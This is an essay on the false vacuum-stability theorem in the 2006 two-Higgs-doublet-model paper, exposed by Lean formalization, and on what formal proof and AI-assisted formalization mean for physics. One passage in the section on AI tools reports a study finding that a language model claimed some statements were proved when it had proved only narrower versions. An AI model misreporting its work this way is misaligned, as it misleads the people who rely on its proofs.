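### An error that lasted two years

Another stability test for the 2HDM, published in the same journal in 2016, was corrected only two years later. Kannike's 2018 erratum to *Vacuum stability of a general scalar potential of a few fields* added a missing condition for models with real couplings.

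The mistake was an incomplete list of cases. Let h1 and h2 be the sizes of the two doublets, and write

φ1†φ2 = ρh1h2(cos α + i sin α),

with ρ between 0 and 1. To find the lowest value of the quartic part, one has to vary the sizes, ρ and the angle α. Kannike had assumed that when ρ = 1 it was enough to look at cos α = ±1. In fact there can be further solutions with ρ = 1 and other values of α, and the quartic part has to be positive there too.

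In terms of the ball, ρ = 1 means that k is on the surface, and cos α = ±1 means that k2 is zero. Suppose J4(k) = 1 − 2k2². Then J4 equals 1 at every surface point where k2 is zero and at every stationary point inside the ball. But at k = (0, 1, 0), J4 is −1, so the potential is unstable. A test that skips surface points where k2 is nonzero would miss this instability.

Like the 2006 error, an omission of this kind makes a test too lenient, but unlike that error, it affects ordinary potentials. Changing the 2 in this example to 1.9 or 2.1, or slightly changing any other coefficient, leaves J4 negative at the same point. Such potentials fill a region of the parameter space instead of a thin boundary, so a random scan can include them. A direct numerical search for the lowest value of J4 will then disagree with the test.

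Kannike did not say in the erratum how the mistake was found, so this explains why ordinary methods could find it but does not prove that they did. Even an error of this more visible kind may not show in a paper's own plots. The correction did not change the two figures in which Kannike had shown examples of the allowed parameters for the 2HDM.

Other authors in this field have also had to correct stability conditions. Song and Qi's *Erratum* (2025) concerns conditions they had published a year earlier for a potential with two real fields and the Higgs boson.

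## Which later results are affected

Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work, because many authors use only the quartic part of the potential and the error concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable. The 2006 authors also write that it affects only this marginal case. Tooby-Smith believes that the 2006 paper's results on symmetry breaking and Higgs masses mostly still hold, though he did not examine them.

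Both judgments are correct for two doublets, and for a stronger reason than those given. A two-doublet potential that condition C wrongly accepts has no minimum anywhere, so nobody could have built a working model on it. This guarantee does not hold for three doublets, and two later papers by members of the 2006 team repeat the false claim for three or more doublets.

### The rest of the 2006 paper

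To find the vacuum, Maniatis and colleagues list in Theorem 2 the stationary points of V, where its slope is zero. The theorem is pure algebra and holds whether or not V has a lower bound.

Theorem 3 identifies the vacuum from that list. In an acceptable vacuum the photon has no mass, which requires one doublet to be a multiple of the other, so that |k| = 1. Each stationary point of this kind has a Lagrange multiplier, written ω here to distinguish it from the u of Theorem 1. According to Theorem 3, an acceptable vacuum requires ξ0 < |ξ| and is the stationary point with the largest positive ω.

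The proof compares two such points. If they have the values (K0, K) and (K0′, K′) and the multipliers ω and ω′, then

V − V′ = (ω′ − ω)(K0K0′ − K·K′).

The last bracket is positive unless K and K′ point in the same direction, so the point with the larger multiplier has the lower energy.

Besides a lower bound on V, this proof assumes that V has a global minimum. It also rules out two stationary points in the same direction by using the fact that V is negative at every stationary point except zero fields. Potentials that are stable in the strong or weak sense meet both requirements, but marginally stable ones can fail them. For example, |φ1 − φ2|⁴ is stationary and equal to zero wherever φ1 = φ2, even if the fields are nonzero. In the August 2006 version, the section on symmetry breaking begins its derivation with "we assume the potential to be stable", although some of its steps use the weak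 condition. The corrected text of *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general two-Higgs-doublet model* removes this ambiguity by opening its section on stationary points with a statement that what follows applies only to strong or weak stability.

The mass formulas depend even less on Theorem 1. A Higgs boson's mass depends on how steeply V rises around the vacuum. The charged Higgs boson's squared mass, for example, is 2ωv0², where v0 is the measured background value of the Higgs field, about 246 GeV. Deriving such formulas requires a point where the slope of V is zero and the second derivatives of V at that point, so the behavior of V at very large fields doesn't affect them.

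Of the two worked models, the one by Gunion and others uses only strong stability. They also studied it numerically, after checking that the strict inequalities held. In one example they set λ1 = λ2 and varied both, with λ3 = 0.1, λ4 = 0.2 and λ5 = λ6 = 0.4. They found that the obvious candidate for the vacuum, where |φ1| = v1 and |φ2| = v2, is the lowest point only for positive λ1. For negative λ1, another minimum is lower. This switch is unrelated to borderline stability, because it happens at λ1 = 0, where λ1 + λ3 is 0.1 and κ is 0.4, well above its limit of −0.4.

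### Why the wrongly accepted potentials have no vacuum

In terms of the K's, Tooby-Smith's counterexample is

V = K2 + (K0 − K1)².

For any fields with K0 greater than K1, raising K0 and K1 by the same small amount leaves V unchanged but increases K0² − K1². Since K2² + K3² can be as large as K0² − K1², K2 can then be lowered a little, which lowers V. So these fields are not at a minimum.

The remaining fields have K0 = K1, so K2, K3 and V are all zero. If K0 is positive, a small step to negative K2 lowers V, because the step need only increase (K0 − K1)² in proportion to K2⁴. If K0 is zero, V falls along any ray with negative k2. The potential therefore has no minimum, not even a local one.

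The same is true of every two-doublet potential that condition C wrongly accepts. Neither the 2006 paper nor Tooby-Smith's makes this argument, but it is short. As shown earlier, condition C goes wrong only if J4 has a single zero, at a point p on the surface of the ball, and there is a tangent direction w with Aw = 0 and ξ·w negative. Multiplying the earlier expansion of J4 by K0² gives

V = ξ0K0 + ξ·K + (K − K0p)·A(K − K0p) − u(K0² − |K|²).

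Suppose K0 is greater than p·K. Choose a small positive t, add s to K0, and add sp + tw to K, where

s = (2t w·K + t²) / (2(K0 − p·K)).

This choice of s leaves K0² − |K|² unchanged, so the new values still belong to some pair of fields. The term with A does not change either, because Aw = 0, and s drops out of the linear terms because J2(p) = 0. The only change in V is tξ·w, which is negative, so V slopes downward at all such points.

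The remaining points are those with K = K0p. V is zero on this ray and falls away from it towards w, because J2 decreases in proportion to the angle from the ray while J4 increases only as the fourth power of that angle. The point where all fields are zero is not a minimum either, since V decreases along the neighboring rays.

So Theorem 2 lists only zero fields for such a potential, which leaves no candidate for Theorem 3. A physicist who followed the whole 2006 procedure would have accepted the potential at the first stage and rejected it at the second. More generally, if a later paper tests a two-doublet potential with Theorem 1 and then correctly finds a minimum of the same potential, the theorem cannot have given a wrong answer about its stability. This holds for the fourteen-parameter potential without quantum corrections, and it relies on the earlier description of the failing cases,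 which nobody has yet checked in Lean.

### The supersymmetric model at the borderline

The minimal supersymmetric model (MSSM) is the natural place to worry about the marginal case, because its quartic part always vanishes in some directions. Supersymmetry leaves no freedom in the quartic part. It depends only on g and g′, the strengths of the two electroweak forces. Maniatis and colleagues give its coefficients as η00 = g²/8, η = 0, and E diagonal with entries −g²/8, −g²/8 and g′²/8. Inserting these into J4 gives

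J4(k) = [(g² + g′²)k3² + g²(1 − |k|²)]/8.

Neither term is ever negative, and both are zero only on the circle where |k| = 1 and k3 = 0. Physicists call the directions on this circle D-flat. The lowest value of J2 there is ξ0 − √(ξ1² + ξ2²). The authors require this value to be positive, so everything they derive for the MSSM, including its single vacuum and its mass formulas, belongs to the weak case.

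What if the number is exactly zero? The original Theorem 1 would have called the potential marginally stable. Here that verdict is correct, and the uniform bound confirms it. With ξ0 = √(ξ1² + ξ2²), the sum ξ0 + ξ1k1 + ξ2k2 is never negative in the ball, so J2 is at least ξ3k3. Wherever J2 is negative, then,

J2² ≤ ξ3²k3² ≤ M·J4, with M = 8ξ3²/(g² + g′²).

The potential is stable, and V never drops below −M/4, which is −2ξ3²/(g² + g′²).

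The potential V still has no vacuum unless ξ3 is zero. For V to reach its lower limit, K3 must equal −4ξ3/(g² + g′²) and the other terms must vanish, but those terms vanish only if K3 is zero. V can get arbitrarily close to the limit, but only as the fields grow without bound.

The formulas of the 2006 paper show the same thing from the weak side. Let d = √(ξ0² − ξ1² − ξ2²), which shrinks to zero at the borderline. Combining the paper's expressions for the multiplier and for K0 gives the size of the fields in the vacuum:

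K0 = 4ξ0(|ξ3| − d) / (d(g² + g′²)).

As d approaches zero, K0 grows without limit, and the masses of the W and Z bosons grow with it. The Z boson's squared mass is 2ξ0(|ξ3| − d)/d, so a realistic model, which must match the measured value, stays away from the borderline.

A standard set of MSSM parameters plotted in the paper is far from the borderline. In units of GeV², ξ0 is about 77,470, ξ3 about 80,010 and √(ξ1² + ξ2²) about 15,340. These values make d about 75,940, and the formula then gives a Z mass of 91.2 GeV, which matches experiment. To reach the borderline with the same ξ0, √(ξ1² + ξ2²) would have to be about five times as large.

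### Three or more doublets

*Stability and symmetry breaking in the general three-Higgs-doublet model* (Maniatis and Nachtmann, 2014) extends the method to three doublets. The potential has 54 parameters and k has eight components instead of three, but J2 and J4 keep their form. The paper again states that condition C, applied to every allowed direction, is "necessary and sufficient" for a model to be at least marginally stable. *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general n-Higgs-doublet model* (Maniatis and Nachtmann, 2015) makes the same statement for any number n of doublets, where the potential has n²(n² + 3)/2 parameters.

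Both statements are false. For three doublets, it is enough to add one term to Tooby-Smith's potential:

V = 2 Im(φ1†φ2) + |φ1 − φ2|⁴ + |φ3|⁴.

The quartic part of V vanishes only when φ1 = φ2 and φ3 = 0. The quadratic part is also zero there, so V satisfies condition C. When φ3 = 0, V reduces to the original counterexample, so it has no lower bound. Adding |φ4|⁴, and a matching term for each further doublet, extends the counterexample to more doublets.

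The three-doublet paper received an erratum in October 2015. The erratum is unlikely to have addressed this claim, because the n-doublet paper, which was in press at the time, contains it too. Tooby-Smith does not discuss either paper.

The two simple models that Maniatis and Nachtmann use to illustrate the three-doublet method are safe. In the first, the quartic part is a positive multiple of the squared total size of the fields, so J4 is a positive constant and the model is strongly stable. In the second, the potential is

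V = m1²|φ1|² + m2²|φ2|² − μ²|φ3|² + λ|φ3|⁴,

with all four coefficients m1², m2², μ² and λ positive. Its quartic part vanishes when φ3 = 0, but the quadratic part is then positive for all non-zero fields, so the model is weakly stable.

The rest of the three-doublet analysis assumes a stable potential and takes the stationary point with the lowest V as the vacuum. With two doublets, the search for a vacuum would have exposed any wrongly accepted potential. With three it may not, as the following potential shows:

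V = 2 Im(φ1†φ2) + |φ1 − φ2|⁴ + |φ3|⁴ − 2|φ3|² + 2|φ3|²(|φ1|² + |φ2|²).

The quartic part again vanishes only when φ1 = φ2 and φ3 = 0, where the quadratic part is zero. Condition C accepts the potential, and setting φ3 = 0 again shows that it has no lower limit. But now there is a respectable-looking vacuum at φ1 = φ2 = 0 and |φ3| = 1, where V = −1. To see that it is a local minimum, note that 2 Im(φ1†φ2) is at least −(|φ1|² + |φ2|²). It follows that

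V ≥ −1 + (|φ3|² − 1)² + (2|φ3|² − 1)(|φ1|² + |φ2|²),

which is at least −1 whenever |φ3|² is at least ½.

In this vacuum, every Higgs boson has a positive squared mass and the photon is massless. The vacuum is also the lowest stationary point, as the others have V = 0 and V ≈ −0.57. But V is far lower elsewhere, so the fields could eventually escape. A physicist who relied on condition C and then compared the stationary points would wrongly conclude that this vacuum is the state of lowest energy.

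This potential is as finely tuned as the original counterexample, but the general claim in the two papers still needs the uniform bound that corrects the 2006 theorem.

### Other work on two doublets

Many papers use the K's without using Theorem 1. Sartore, Maniatis and colleagues (2022), in *The general Two-Higgs Doublet Model in a gauge-invariant form*, cite the 2006 paper for the method and for its treatment of symmetry breaking. They assume from the start that the potential is stable, so the error in Theorem 1 doesn't affect their derivation of the Higgs masses, which uses the derivatives of V at a minimum. Their mass matrices don't depend on the particular form of V, so they apply even when quantum corrections change it.

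The error does not affect papers that use only the quartic part and require J4 to be positive everywhere. If a paper requires only that J4 be at least zero, the full potential can still be unstable. Overlooking this would be a different mistake from the one in Theorem 1, which includes a condition on J2 at the zeros of J4.

Plots of the allowed region of parameter space look the same as before, since the wrongly accepted potentials take up no volume.

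Papers that deliberately choose borderline potentials are the most worth checking. One reason to choose such potentials is the multiple point principle, the idea that the parameters in nature take values for which several vacua have the same energy. Even for these papers, the risk is limited. If the analysis finds actual minima of a two-doublet potential, its results are safe by the argument above. If it considers very large fields and drops the quadratic part, then J2 is zero everywhere and condition C reduces to J4 ≥ 0, which is correct for the remaining quartic part.

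The error could cause a real problem in a paper that classifies borderline potentials as stable, keeps the quadratic part, and never looks for a vacuum, such as a mathematical description of the exact boundary of the stable region. Tooby-Smith names no paper whose conclusions change, but he presents his view as an expectation and does not report searching the citing papers.

### A test for authors who cited Theorem 1

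Three questions settle most cases.

1. Did the result need the quadratic part? If the author required J4 to be positive everywhere, the potential is stable whatever J2 is.
2. Did it include the borderline? If the author required J2 to be positive wherever J4 is zero, only strong and weak potentials remain, and these are all stable.
3. Did it rely on the test to show that a potential is stable? If the author used Theorem 1 only to rule potentials out, the result stands, because every potential that fails condition C really is unstable.

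An author needs to check further only if the answer to all three questions is yes. With two doublets, finding a minimum of the potential is enough to show that it is stable. If no minimum has been found, the author can use the earlier criterion without M, under which a potential that passes condition C is unstable exactly when some u on the list is an eigenvalue of E with f(u), f′(u) and g(u) all zero and ξ⊥ not zero. With three or more doublets, finding a minimum proves nothing about the lower limit, so the author has to test the uniform bound directly.

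## What one error says about other physics papers

Tooby-Smith writes that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had previously found a non-trivial error in a physics research paper by formalizing it. The 2HDM paper was one of the first that anyone formalized, and it was chosen as a safe case. Since it contained a false theorem, one could make the "worrying extrapolation" that many other papers do too. He sees this as a strong motive for making formal verification "the gold standard for physics papers".

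The claim to be first is wrong, because a similar case dates from 2020. The extrapolation to other physics papers may be right, but people had formalized so few papers by March 2026 that the true error rate could be a few percent or more than half.

### An earlier error, in quantum game theory

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, Alice and Bob, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 point each.

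In *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies*, Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein (1999) gave the players quantum moves. Each player acts on one of two quantum bits that start out entangled, so their states cannot be described separately. The last part of the paper covers an unfair contest in which Alice may use any move but Bob only classical ones. An angle θ labels Bob's moves, from 0 for cooperating to π for defecting. According to the paper, Alice has a "miracle move" that earns her at least 3 points whatever Bob does and leaves him with at most 1/2.

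Bordg, Lachnitt and He (2020), in *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL*, showed that this is false. They had been building a library of quantum computing in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and came across the error while formalizing the game. When the entanglement is as strong as possible, the payoffs against the miracle move are

Alice: 3 − 2 sin θ

Bob: (1 + sin θ)/2.

If Bob plays θ = π/2, halfway between cooperating and defecting, both players get 1 point. This is also his best reply to the miracle move, so Alice gets no more from it than she would if both defected. A later paper repeated the false claim, giving Alice's payoff as 3 + 2 sin θ.

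*Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*, a 2019 preprint, had already described the flaw. Eisert and his co-authors acknowledged it and found a way to restore their conclusion about the miracle move. Physical Review Letters published their erratum in 2020.

This was a false claim in a highly cited paper in a leading physics journal, and it had stood for twenty years. It is hard to define "non-trivial" in a way that excludes it. Nor can it be excluded because quantum game theory is closer to mathematics than to physics, since the same is true of the 2006 theorem. He may still have found the first such error in particle physics, or the first with Lean. He also had Lean check the disproof, whereas Bordg and colleagues present theirs as an ordinary calculation.

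### The generalized quantum Stein's lemma

Tooby-Smith mentions one predecessor, the formalization of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, which turned up only minor imprecisions. When an experimenter has to tell many copies of one quantum state from a set of alternatives, the lemma gives the rate at which the chance of a certain kind of mistake shrinks as the number of copies grows. The original proof appeared in 2010. In 2023, before anyone had formalized it, other researchers found a gap in it, and the search for a correct proof began.

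Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, worked from a new proof that Hayashi and Yamasaki published in 2024. Most of the problems they found involve infinite quantities. The proof uses relative entropy, a measure of how different two states are, which can be infinite. At one point it subtracts one relative entropy from another, which is undefined if both are infinite. Elsewhere it starts from "any sequence" of states and repeatedly shrinks a gap by a fixed factor, but an infinite gap would stay infinite. Meiburg and colleagues avoided the first problem by using only sums, and the second by first showing that a sequence with a finite gap exists.

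Meiburg and colleagues could have missed the subtraction problem. Lean's libraries often assign a dummy value to an expression that has no meaning. For example, dividing by zero gives zero. If they had also set infinite relative entropies to zero, Lean would have accepted the subtraction. They instead used a number system that includes infinity, which made the proof harder to write. So whether a proof assistant exposes a mistake can depend on how its user writes the definitions.

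"Minor" is a fair description of these problems, since the theorem is true and the proof needed only small repairs. The formalization was not quite complete in October 2025, because it still assumed several standard facts about relative entropy.

### What one error in a handful of papers shows

To estimate how common such errors are, one needs to know how many papers people had formalized, including those without errors. A short list of research-level physics up to Tooby-Smith's paper looks like this:

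| Work | Formalized | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma (1999) | Isabelle, by 2020 | one false claim |
| Generalized quantum Stein's lemma (2024 proof) | Lean, 2025 | minor imprecisions |
| Three papers on quantum computing | Lean, by February 2026 | all three formalized |
| Stability of the 2HDM (2006) | Lean, March 2026 | one false theorem |

The three quantum-computing papers come from *MerLean* (2026), which describes an AI system that translates papers into Lean. I count them as having no false results.

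 This is an assumption, since a successful translation does not rule out small repairs along the way.

Most other physics in proof assistants came from textbooks, including the work on optics, special relativity and thermodynamics that Krippendorf and colleagues mention. But Physlib also holds some string theory results that might count as research, and adding them to the list would lower the error rate.

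If we leave out the quantum game, as Tooby-Smith did, there is one false result in five papers. Suppose that, before seeing any of them, we considered every error rate p from 0 to 100% equally likely. After one error in five papers, the probability of each rate is proportional to p(1 − p)⁴, and the true rate has a 95% chance of being between about 4% and 64%. If we include the quantum game, there are two errors in six papers, and the range becomes 10% to 71%. Even 20 errors in 100 papers would leave a range of 13% to 29%.

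These few cases are evidence against a very low error rate. If only one paper in 100 had an error like this, a group of five papers would contain at least one about 5% of the time, and a group of six would contain two or more about 0.15% of the time. If one paper in 20 had such an error, those chances would be about 23% and 3%.

With so little data, the estimate also depends heavily on the starting assumption. If a physicist expects 5% of papers to contain such an error, and holds this view about as firmly as if it came from 20 earlier papers, finding one error in five more papers would raise that estimate only to 8%.

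All of these figures are valid only if the papers are a random sample and people report every outcome, and neither is true. Someone who formalizes a paper and finds nothing wrong may just add the result to a library, while an error is worth a paper of its own. If the 2006 theorem had been correct, Tooby-Smith's work might never have appeared in a list like the one above.

### Selection and severity

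Tooby-Smith's extrapolation depends on how he chose the paper. If a paper that looked easy and reliable was wrong, a typical one should be at least as likely to be wrong. But the papers that are easiest to formalize also make the most exact claims, which a single exception can refute. A paper that estimates a decay rate to within a few percent may contain a worse mistake, such as a wrong numerical factor, but a borderline case will not make its estimate false.

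The sample is also narrow. Five of the six works concern quantum information or quantum games, and the sixth is a theorem about polynomials. Any rate they suggest applies to mathematical work in theoretical physics and is weak evidence about papers based on data analysis or simulations.

The rate also depends on how serious an error has to be to count. The 2006 theorem was false, but it has little effect on later work. The claim about the miracle move was false too, and another paper repeated it, but its authors could restore their conclusion. Neither Tooby-Smith nor Bordg and colleagues report that the error they found led to a wrong experimental prediction. The literature could therefore contain many false theorems of this kind while physicists' practical conclusions remain mostly sound.

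### Broken proofs and false theorems in mathematics

Formalizing mathematics has exposed errors too, and in some well-known cases the theorem survived. *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*, a New Scientist article by Alex Wilkins, describes one such case. According to a summary Wheeler (2024) posted to a mailing list in December, mathematicians found the error by accident while working on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. The faulty proof underlies a widely used branch of modern mathematics, but mathematicians quickly repaired it.

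The 2006 theorem was itself false, so it could harm even someone who only used the theorem, whereas a broken proof of a true theorem would not.

She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, give examples of both from statistics. Their software directs AI agents to translate a paper's proofs into Lean step by step, and it labels a false conclusion differently from a faulty argument whose conclusion may still be true. They tested it on the original versions of three published papers that their authors had already corrected. Two of the corrections repair the proof of a true theorem, and the third changes a false statement. The software found all three errors at the steps identified in the corrections, along with further problems that She and Wang confirmed by hand.

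One of these papers, on a method for drawing random samples, resembles the 2HDM case. It presents a corollary as "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but the theorem requires a bound that some of the corollary's cases do not satisfy. The software proved in Lean that the bound fails exactly when a parameter β lies between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58). The paper's own correction, posted seven years later, gives the same range.

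She and Wang chose these papers because they contained known errors, so their results show that AI can find such errors but not how common they are.

### The case for a gold standard

Tooby-Smith argued for formalization in *A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics* (October 2025), before he found the error. The fullest published discussion since then is by Krippendorf and colleagues, including Tooby-Smith, so it is not an independent reaction. Their proposal is milder than a gold standard. In mathematically oriented areas, they expect formal code to accompany papers and become a common first check on submitted work.

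The 2HDM case supports at least that much, since Lean forced Tooby-Smith to deal with rare cases that ordinary checks had missed.

Krippendorf and colleagues add that an AI model can produce a derivation in minutes that an expert needs days to check. If the derivation comes with a formal proof, they argue, the expert can concentrate on whether the statement and its assumptions are the right ones.

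Xena reports that around 45% of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers from October came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had none. This is only weak evidence that formal proofs help, because even if Lean code made no difference, three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

Formal proof can also establish claims about whole classes of models. Krippendorf and colleagues hope for theorems that rule out every model of a certain type, or that identify signs of string theory that must appear at low energies. Such theorems, like the 2006 one, are false if there is even one exception.

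### The objections

The most obvious objection to formalizing physics papers is the time it takes. According to *PaperFormalizer* (2026), formalizing a research paper by hand can take weeks of work from someone fluent in both Lean and the paper's field. Krippendorf and colleagues say that a step that takes one line on paper can take a day in Lean. Few physicists would spend that time on a calculation that nobody will use again. The reply is that AI now writes much of the Lean code, and that each addition to a shared library makes the next paper easier to formalize.

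Approximations are a harder problem. Physicists routinely drop small terms or use methods that work well but lack a rigorous justification. Krippendorf and colleagues answer that a formal proof can start from any assumptions. An author can state an approximation as a hypothesis, with a bound on its error and the range in which it applies, and then prove what follows. They argue that physicists don't usually write these details down and that formalization would force them to.

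Assuming an approximation works when the author can give a bound. If the approximation is the doubtful step, assuming it does not resolve the doubt. *AxQM* (2026), which collects quantum-mechanics problems for testing AI provers, identifies this as a common fault in formalized physics. The formalizer moves a critical step into the hypotheses, and Lean then checks only the easier steps that remain.

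*AxQM* also gives an example, from an existing benchmark, of the logical mistake behind condition C. The formal statement has the form "for every m there is a K such that f(m) ≤ K/m". The intended claim is presumably that a single K works for every m, so that f shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. As written, K can depend on m, and choosing K = m·f(m) makes the statement true for any f. Lean accepts the proof, so requiring Lean code would not by itself have excluded this kind of mistake.

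Finally, a proof assistant cannot test whether a model describes nature. Lean can check a proof that a 2HDM potential has a lower limit, but not whether a second Higgs doublet exists. Krippendorf and colleagues leave that question to experiment. They recommend checking each definition by proving that it has the expected symmetries, limits and special cases, much as programmers test their code. They also warn that a formal theory may draw attention to loopholes and boundary cases while hiding the physical meaning. In subjects that don't suit formal proof, such as history, they add that formalization can do harm by making work seem more trustworthy than it is.

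The proposal therefore makes most sense for papers like the 2006 one, whose main result is an exact mathematical statement that other physicists will rely on. If a paper's main uncertainty comes from an approximation or a choice of model, a checked derivation would still be useful, but calling it a gold standard would overstate the certainty it provides.

### What Physlib covers

The amount of work needed to formalize a physics paper depends heavily on what the library already contains. By November 2026, Physlib had grown to 154,125 lines in 619 files. The separate quantum-information library that later merged with it had about 15,000 lines in October 2025.

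Tooby-Smith's breakdown of the lines by subject shows how uneven the coverage is:

| Subject | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Relativity | 27,545 |
| Quantum field theory | 20,162 |
| Particle physics | 19,104 |
| Quantum mechanics | 13,057 |
| Electromagnetism | 9,442 |
| Fluid dynamics | 1,361 |
| Condensed matter | 1,003 |
| Thermodynamics | 432 |
| Optics | 48 |

The first three subjects make up 43% of the library, while condensed matter, one of the largest fields of physics, makes up less than 1%. A particle physicist can start from Maxwell's equations, the Standard Model Lagrangian or Wick's theorem (a standard tool for calculations in quantum field theory), which are already in the library. Someone in optics would have to build most of the foundations first, so a rule that applied to every physics journal would require far more work in some fields than in others.

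### What AI has made feasible

AI has already cut the time needed to write the code. *MerLean* reports that its system formalized the three quantum-computing papers, with a total of 114 statements, in under 42 hours. Theorems took about 40 minutes on average, and definitions took 18. People reviewed the new definitions and axioms. The system is fast partly because it treats results cited in the papers as axioms, so the proofs are only as reliable as those results.

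The financial cost can also be small. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) describes how one physicist used AI to formalize 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, within a month for about $50. Lean accepted all 200, but a language model that compared the formal statements with the originals judged that only 72% preserved the logical structure, compared with 92% for a standard set of olympiad mathematics problems. Meadows and colleagues attribute the difference to Lean's lack of direct support for some physics notation. The figures are rough, because the judge was a small model and the systems that wrote the code are now more than one generation old.

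The software that She and Wang built addresses the objection from Bastounis and colleagues that AI-written Lean code may not follow the written proof. Its agents must follow the paper's proof and stop where a step fails. A second agent must then confirm the problem, if possible with a counterexample that Lean has checked. When She and Wang gave the same papers to the same language model with access to Lean but without these rules, it classified fewer results correctly on the longest paper. It also reported some statements as proved when it had proved only a narrower version.

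Such a system would have had a good chance of catching the 2006 error, because the paper's argument fails at a definite step and the counterexample is short. *PaperFormalizer* is for authors who want to check their own work even earlier. The software points out gaps and suggests repairs, but the author decides what the paper claims. Such help would have been useful in August 2006, when the authors changed > to ≥.

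As Lean code becomes easier to write, reviewing it becomes most of the work. Krippendorf and colleagues find AI good at proofs but weaker at choosing definitions and organizing a library, the tasks on which human reviewers spend their effort. They complain that this work earns little credit, and that people who let AI do everything may never acquire the judgment it requires. In November Physlib had 78 contributions waiting for review and received about five new ones a day. Its maintainers have opened a second library, PhyslibAlpha, which accepts work after a single, lighter review.

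Researchers could use the same tools to answer Tooby-Smith's question about how many papers would fail. At *MerLean*'s pace of about 13 hours per paper, a random sample of 100 theoretical papers would take about 1,300 hours of computing time, or 55 days if processed one at a time. People would still have to compare the formalized main statements with the papers and confirm each suspected error. They would also have to report how many papers could not be formalized.
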